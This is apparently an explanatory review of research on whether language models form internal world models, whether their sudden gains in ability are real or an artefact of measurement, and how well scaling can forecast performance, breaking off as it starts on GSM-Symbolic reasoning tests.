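In mid-2024 a group of student researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda studied how Othello-GPT calculates its board. Mitchell describes two of the units they found in the network. One was active when a player had just moved to A4 and discs were already on B4 and C4, and it marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The other applied the rule that B4 is empty if "B4" has not appeared before "A4" in the list of moves.

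There were many such rules, each covering a small part of the board. Some were wrong in certain positions, and some contradicted each other, but together they nearly always gave the right board. The students conjectured that the network adds up many of these rules of thumb, or heuristics, and has no short general procedure for updating the board. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

The experiments with edited boards still hold, because a probe can read the board from the network and changing it changes the moves, however the network calculates it. But the students' finding calls into question whether the network has a compact model. A person who knows the rules of Othello can play on a board of 10 by 10 squares, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to squares that weren't there before. Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions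 by piling circles on circles.

Millière and Buckner add, correctly, that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal model of the board to play out several future moves and choose the best. But it was trained on games of random legal moves, so searching for winning moves would not have improved its predictions.

### Routes through Manhattan

Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues designed tests for the coherence of a model's implicit world model. Their paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first shows why legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because almost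 every position allows a disc in any column.

The researchers' main example was a street map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, one for each street. The researchers trained one transformer from scratch on the shortest routes. They trained a second on routes that were shortest after they had randomly altered the street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third on random walks.

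All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. For pairs of points that had not appeared together in training, the model trained on shortest routes found the best route 97% of the time.

The new tests compared pairs of routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for each. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1. They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

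| Routes used in training | Intersection identified by probe | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The 1% chance of a detour applied at every turn, and the shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes of that length would include at least one detour. The first model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Its training data had no examples of drivers leaving the shortest path, and it had apparently learned nothing about how to get back on course.

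Training on random walks gave much better results because the walks include every kind of wrong turn. Quanta Magazine reported that performance "cratered" when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, but it did not mention the model trained on random walks. That model still produced valid routes 99% of the time at the same level of disruption, and 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

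Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street network implied by that model's routes, adding a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. The resulting map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. To check whether random errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random. But the model coped well with most detours, so an incoherent map doesn't necessarily make a system fragile.

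On the same tests, a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well and played near-perfect games even after detours. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games usually didn't recognise when two openings had led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random sequences learned more of the underlying structure than those trained on purposeful ones. The random training sets were also far larger in both cases, so the greater variety of random sequences may not be the only reason.

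### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

The second study from Vafa's group asks whether a network that predicts well has learned the reason why its predictions work. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

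In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if it had been using something like Newton's law.

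In a larger version of the test, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) but not on distance. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and the software recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

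The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. The network may still have learned something general about orbits, because orbits can be predicted without calculating forces, as Kepler did.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the failure in *From Kepler to Newton*. They noticed that Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network therefore started with no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it learned the order only roughly in training. Without accurate positions, it could not work out r, which it needed to calculate the force.

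Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes of the network's internal activity recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only the last two positions, the reverse was true.

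A standard approximation helps explain this. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is about

rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where rₙ is its current position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that has only two positions can get the planet's velocity from the difference between them, but still needs the acceleration to know how the path will bend. A network with 100 positions can fit a curve to them and extend it. Networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so Kepler's approach was the better one for the task they had.

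Liu and colleagues still agree with Vafa's group that accurate prediction is not enough. They speculate that only a network that has learned the mechanism could handle situations very different from its training. Their experiment is simpler than the original, with idealised orbits around one fixed sun. They also used only probes, and didn't edit the forces inside a network to see whether its predictions changed.

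Vafa's group also returned to Othello in 2025, with newly trained networks. When they trained these networks further to output the whole board, the board was often wrong in places but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Some errors are to be expected, since even a probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly, as Nanda's best one did, will get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if the errors are independent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves, which is all that their training rewards. What they recover still helps with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could learn to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

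### Tests of general-purpose models

The networks in the Othello, Manhattan and orbit experiments were small by current standards, and each learned a single task. The evidence on large general models is more recent, and it is much less detailed because researchers often can't examine or edit the internal activity of commercial systems.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. They then gave it pairs of different clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and checked whether it would accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. It could therefore solve the puzzles without keeping a consistent record of which arrangements were still possible, at least under the prompts they used.

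Their 2025 study included a small test of three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. The prompt described a planet orbiting the Sun but called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. These models can certainly state Newton's law if asked, so the test measured whether they would recognise that it applied here. A physicist might have done so, but a model could miss the connection and still know the law.

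Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have “mental” models*, used psychologists' methods for studying how people picture machines. They asked language models to estimate how much a pulley system would multiply a person's effort. The estimates matched the exact answer only slightly more often than chance, but they rose and fell with the true values. The models also took account of the number of ropes and pulleys and ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness.

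Next, Robertson and Wolff paired a working pulley system with a fake one made of unconnected parts. The models chose the working system as the more powerful 84% of the time, but their written explanations treated both as connected. The researchers suggest that the models have an internal picture of the machine that does not reach these explanations. The working diagrams may instead have looked more like diagrams of powerful pulley systems in the training data. Intervening on the models' internal activity could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study examined only their outputs.

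Researchers can also train a language model to be a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five simulated environments described in text. With enough training, the models captured coherently how the environments behaved, and they improved predictably with more data and larger networks. They also helped other AI systems. For example, using them to check GPT-4o's actions in advance raised its performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 5.5%.

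This is good evidence that a language model can learn to predict the consequences of actions in a limited environment. It is weaker evidence of what a model learns from ordinary pretraining, since the researchers trained these models specifically to do this. The benefits also depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. Similarly, only the Manhattan model trained on wandering routes could cope with frequent detours.

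Chess seems to offer a simple test, because a player who loses track of the board will eventually attempt an illegal move. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports results from ChessBench, which measures how well language models play chess. In July 2026 the highest-rated model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rating of 1149, about the level of a novice or casual player. It lost up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and some weaker models lost about a third of theirs that way. From these results, jonathan concludes that language models do not maintain an adequate model of the board.

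The figures don't support such a sweeping conclusion. If the model makes 40 moves in a game, losing 8.5% of games through illegal moves means about one illegal move in 450. That is much worse than a competent human player, but hard to achieve without tracking the position fairly well. The post's main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time by itself but 73% of the time when given a list of them. Choosing a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so a model that still fails more than a quarter of the time must have some other problem, such as misreading the instructions or giving its answer in the wrong form.

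This kind of behavioural test is even harder to interpret with reasoning models. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem, which would have been nearly impossible without some record of where the lift and its passengers were. But a reasoning model can write that record down as it works. The plan therefore shows that the whole system can keep track of a situation, but not how much of the record is inside the network.

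### Why the evidence points both ways

Researchers now widely accept that a network trained only to predict the next token can form and use an internal representation of the situation behind its data. The evidence is strongest for small networks such as Othello-GPT, because the researchers knew the true state of the board and could edit the network's representation of it. Mitchell, who is sceptical of stronger claims, agrees that the network's activity captures something causal and relevant to its task. Othello-GPT isn't a model of human language, but it is a counterexample to any argument that next-token training by itself rules out a world model in the weak sense.

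It remains disputed whether large language models have compact, coherent world models that they can apply to unfamiliar situations. Mitchell concluded in 2025 that strong evidence for this was lacking. Sutskever's claim goes well beyond what the probes for places and dates can support. Quanta Magazine also goes beyond its evidence when it says that today's generative AI systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models. Its two main examples, Othello and Manhattan, come from small networks trained on one task each.

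The experiments are compatible because they test different things. Li's and Nanda's groups examined what a network uses for the task it was trained on. Vafa's group examined what happens when the task changes because a driver has to take a detour or the network has to predict a force instead of a position. Training rewards a network only for the predictions it has to make, so it can learn a representation that works well for those predictions but is of little use for anything else.

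Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word removes much of the disagreement. Without the term "world model", both sides could accept that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and uses it to choose moves, and that a network trained only on shortest routes fails after one wrong turn. They would still disagree about what further training can achieve. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself if the training data include enough video, 3D simulations and other non-text material, while LeCun expects that it will require a different kind of network.

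## Are sudden gains in ability real or a product of the measurement?

Companies that expect world models to form with more training are predicting how systems that nobody has built yet will turn out. Researchers usually make such predictions by testing small, medium and large models and extending the trend to larger ones. In 2022 researchers mostly at Google collected tasks on which this method had failed, because scores stayed at the level of guessing until models reached a certain size and then rose sharply. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University argued that the jumps came largely from how the answers were scored, and the university presented this as reassuring news about AI safety. Later experiments have restored support for part of the 2022 claim.

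### Flat scores and sudden jumps

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the average of −log P(true next token) over a body of text. It falls as the model's predictions improve. When developers add weights, text and training computation, the loss falls predictably, along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

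Scores on particular tasks don't always behave like this. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores. Much of the later dispute is about whether some other measurement of the smaller models could have revealed a trend that their scores did not.

One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in the version with 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models from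 three families did no better than guessing at about 10²² operations or fewer, but much better at 3 to 5 × 10²³. Some prompting techniques also worked only in large models. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning was no better than asking for a direct answer until about 10²³ operations.

Wei and colleagues wrote that the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance with 62 billion weights on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

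"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the main objection to its claim that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so it could make gradual improvement look like a jump. The paper examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were close to random. But it treated the scoring as only a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and the falling loss did not show the model size at which the score would rise.

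### A failure blamed on the design

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "She plays the bass" and "He caught a bass". GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one worked example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues recount that the GPT-3 team suggested the cause might be the model's architecture, which reads text from left to right, or its training to predict the next token. The team proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions.

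This was a reasonable idea, since comparing two sentences seems to require looking back and forth between them. But PaLM also reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token, and it did better than chance once Google scaled it up to 540 billion weights. Training that version took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3. The change of design was therefore unnecessary, though a model that reads in both directions might have succeeded with less training. The measurement of GPT-3 was correct, but the proposed explanation wrongly implied that larger models of the same kind would also fail.

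The case is weaker evidence that the ability appeared *suddenly*. The larger PaLM model is almost nine times the size of the next one down, which had 62 billion weights, and nobody knows how models between those sizes would have scored.

### How a slope can look like a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the warning about exact-match scoring into a precise explanation. They start from a smooth scaling law for the loss on each token,

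loss(N) = (c / N)ᵃ,

where N is the number of weights and c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

p = exp(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. Then the probability of a completely correct answer is

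p × p × … × p = pᴸ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, so its exact-match score is p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise half as large, to 0.95, takes the score to 60%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors uses the same formula, with 1 − ε in place of p. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

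Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five, and will then appear on a graph to have no ability.

Multiple-choice answers are usually a single letter, so there the explanation is a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. A hidden score z rises gradually with the size of the model, s,

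z = a log s + b,

but the test records only whether z is above some threshold τ. The recorded result switches from 0 to 1 although z never jumps. This works most simply for a single question. For the score on a whole test to jump, many of its questions must have thresholds close together.

The arithmetic results fit the argument well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. According to the formula, the negative logarithm of the score should follow a power law. This value is 4.61 for the smallest model and 2.53 for the next. Extending that trend to 175 billion weights gives 0.34, which corresponds to a score of about 72%, close to the actual 80%. A smooth trend would therefore produce roughly the observed jump from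 8% to 80%. But the forecast depends heavily on the smallest model's score. If its true score had been 2% instead of 1%, the same calculation would have predicted 56%.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by asking models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

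"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then examined the published claims about BIG-Bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared when the model was rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

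Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. In one family, larger networks were steadily better at classifying handwritten characters. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as it grew.

The image experiments prove that scoring *can* create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models. The 92% figure is the share of cases that appeared under two metrics, not the share that vanished when the researchers changed the metric. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, the figure would be high whatever caused the jumps. The arithmetic experiments are much better evidence, because the researchers had the models' answers and could score them both ways.

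### What the public heard

The paper's title is a question, but ten days after the preprint appeared, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) announced it under a title that is a statement, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The announcement mentions an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities". It adds that, according to the new paper, "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed".

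By the end, the announcement drops even the "perhaps". It says that we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quotes Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". He also told the institute that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", so the press office was not solely responsible for the overstatement.

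The paper says in its limitations section that it does not rule out emergent abilities in large language models. It concludes that *some* previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages. The announcement also gives the number of metrics as 29, but the published paper has 39.

The paper's own formula doesn't support the reassurance about safety. Suppose a cyberattack requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 60%. Measuring single steps would show steady progress, but only to someone who already knew which steps to test and how to calculate the chance of success from the results.

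Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, published in February 2024, was more balanced. It quotes Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, calling the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for", but it also quotes several critics. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

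Li's objection is about whether the change can be predicted, which is a separate question from whether the curve is sharp. Water, for example, boils abruptly but at a predictable temperature. The shape of a curve also doesn't show whether the model has started to work in a different way, because a smooth average can hide many abrupt changes if a network learns different things at different times. Later research gives different answers on sharpness, predictability and mechanism.

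### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Jason Wei replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but says exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. This is a good reason to care about the jump, but Wei also concedes that the jump may come from the scoring.

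Wei also replies that some jumps remain when the metric changes. On a task that requires converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend. Some BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. On a few tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves, and Wei doubts that any change of metric would make that look smooth.

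Du, Zeng and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and mathematics word problems in both languages), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

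Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, which might look like evidence of gradual learning, but they explain why it isn't. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores

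(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

A model with chance accuracy that puts all its probability on one option gets a Brier score of 0 when that option is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. It can improve to 0.75 by spreading its probability evenly across the options, without becoming more accurate. Before the threshold, no model did better than 0.75. The smooth Brier scores in the mirage paper may partly reflect the same effect. If so, they would be weaker evidence of gradual progress than they seemed.

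Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell to a threshold of 2.2, then climbed gradually. That threshold is not universal, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. They redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in those with lower loss, which explains why a small model with a lot of training can have an ability that a larger one lacks.

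Abrupt changes can also occur within a single training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that, on its tests, models switched abruptly between modes of behaviour during pretraining. The switching also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, so an all-or-nothing metric can't explain it. On ten common datasets, though, performance was stable throughout training.

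In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. They point to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, says only that the suddenness "has been contested" and that emergent abilities might be a mirage. The general claim that the jumps are an illusion has not held up, but the advice to try another metric before reporting a jump has held up.

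### The same model trained many times

Nearly all of these curves are based on one training run per model size. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) investigated what happens when only the seed changes.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. Most published graphs show a single seed at each size. When the researchers plotted their results this way, they could get either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

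The proportion of successful runs and the average score grew gradually with model size, but the most common result changed suddenly. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points, but a researcher who trains one model of each size is more likely to see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed (36%) than any other outcome.

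The choice of metric doesn't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues still found them when they used a continuous measure, each network's loss on the token it predicted worst in each answer. They also found a real minimum size. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though success became the most common result only in larger networks. A researcher with only one run at each size could therefore easily overestimate how large a network has to be to succeed.

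Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from a trained Qwen model with half a billion weights. They gave 80 copies new random weights in the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around or above 25%. The smaller model's copies also formed two groups by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their losses came from a distribution with a single peak (p < 0.001).

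Much of the difference between those groups came from whether a model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Copies that scored near zero had not learned to do this, so their scores are little evidence of how much knowledge they had. The addition experiment is better evidence of differences in ability, but it used networks far smaller than any chatbot.

These results pose problems for both sides. The jumps can be real, because one network has learned a general way to add and another has not. But a jump at 13 billion weights in a single series of models doesn't show that the task requires that many. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that models acquire abilities at similar stages in most training runs, although some runs differ substantially. So the position of a jump is probably not just luck, but one run isn't enough to establish it.

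### Predicting the score of the next model

If researchers could forecast a larger model's exact-match score from a smooth measure such as loss, it wouldn't matter much that the score jumps. In his reply, Wei says he had seen no substantial evidence that this works. Researchers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, but he says other behaviour can't be predicted even from models trained with half as much.

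The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains part of the difficulty in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete may jump a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jumps get close to that height. Someone who measured each jump could see this coming. But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to clear a series of hurdles, and people may not know what these are until somebody has solved the task. Barak concludes that developers could predict exactly what a model's loss would be after ten times as much training and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

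Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reached a similarly cautious conclusion in a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They investigated why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even though pretraining loss isn't. They studied five model families on twelve well-known benchmarks and followed the calculation from each model's raw probabilities to its final score.

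To score a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probabilities the model gives to the available options and divide each by their total. The option with the highest share counts as the model's answer, so the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but marked wrong if one wrong option has the remaining 0.6.

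On one science benchmark, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when the right answer's probability was compared with those of the other options. Accuracy followed computation even less closely. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the effect of a shift in probability between wrong options depends on how close each one was to beating the right answer.

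The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. This significantly qualifies the 2023 paper, which had used the metric to remove the jumps in LaMDA's results. Scores can change smoothly across existing models without giving a reliable forecast for a larger one.

Forecasting has since improved under favourable conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that scores on many tasks follow simple power laws when researchers control the training conditions. Barez and colleagues describe a method from Snell and colleagues (2024), who trained small models further on the target task. The extra training makes the ability appear earlier, and they used the size of this shift for different amounts of extra training to estimate when the ability would appear without it. Using only small models, they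 could predict whether the ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

A fourfold range is modest for developers who want to know what a much larger model will do, and forecasts within it still miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Prescriptive Scaling* also cites large differences between models with similar amounts of training computation, because post-training brings out abilities to different degrees. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes its own method of prediction, still describes reliable forecasts of task performance as a challenge. The part of the 2022 claim about prediction has therefore held up better than the mirage paper's reception suggested, though some of what was unpredictable in 2022 can now be predicted.

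### What changes inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides have been using the wrong definition of emergence. In physics and biology, they say, a system has emergent properties when we can predict its behaviour from a simpler, higher-level description that leaves out the details below. For example, an engineer can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden jump. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the final control loop, but its sudden success wouldn't count as emergence.

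On this definition, researchers have to find out whether the network has reorganised itself, which no graph of test scores can settle. Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT's internal board one of the more promising cases, even though the network did not increase in size. But they say there is only weak evidence that the network used its board to predict legal moves. This seems too dismissive, given the experiments with edited boards, whose results Melanie Mitchell, one of the three authors, tried and failed to disprove.

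In some cases, a new mechanism clearly forms during training. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that has learned to copy earlier patterns will predict C. Barez and colleagues recount how Olsson and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to induction heads, which are attention heads that look back to what followed the earlier A B. In the models they studied, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues then built part of this mechanism into the network's design. Single-layer networks gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper networks gained it sooner. This is good evidence that the mechanism caused the improvement.

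A new mechanism can also develop gradually while the score stays flat. Networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, often memorise the training examples and fail on new ones for a long time, then suddenly get nearly all of them right. This is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined such a network and found that a general method for adding the numbers had been developing throughout the plateau. The test score jumped when that method was complete and the network discarded what it had memorised. The gradual progress didn't show up in the test score, which fits the mirage paper's argument, but the change in how the network solved the problem was also real.

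*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this research with the work on seeds. It compares training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Abilities appeared suddenly but at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task depended on. Other networks don't have such a clear turning point. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually but together produced a sharp change in behaviour. They say it is still unclear which jumps in test scores reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

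If a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, researchers could use it as an early warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this on 30 small transformers with identical designs. Induction depends on an attention head that looks back at the previous token, and this head formed before the ability did. Its formation time predicted almost perfectly which runs would acquire induction sooner (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. The researchers recorded their predictions before they had the results, whereas nearly all evidence for such warnings, according to Barez and colleagues, comes from looking back at completed training runs. But the method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and so far only in small models.

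## Can language models reason and find new mathematics?

Language models scored no better than chance on some tests, including mathematics word problems, until their pretraining loss had fallen far enough. By 2024 the best models correctly answered about 95% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. Researchers mostly at Apple suspected that the models were imitating worked solutions from their training data, and their experiments became a prominent part of the case that language models don't really reason. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

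### Changed numbers and small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, which excludes reciting a memorised solution. To test for it, they turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The new numbers were close to the originals, so the arithmetic was about as hard. They also wrote longer versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large phone bills, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer.

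In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
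|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
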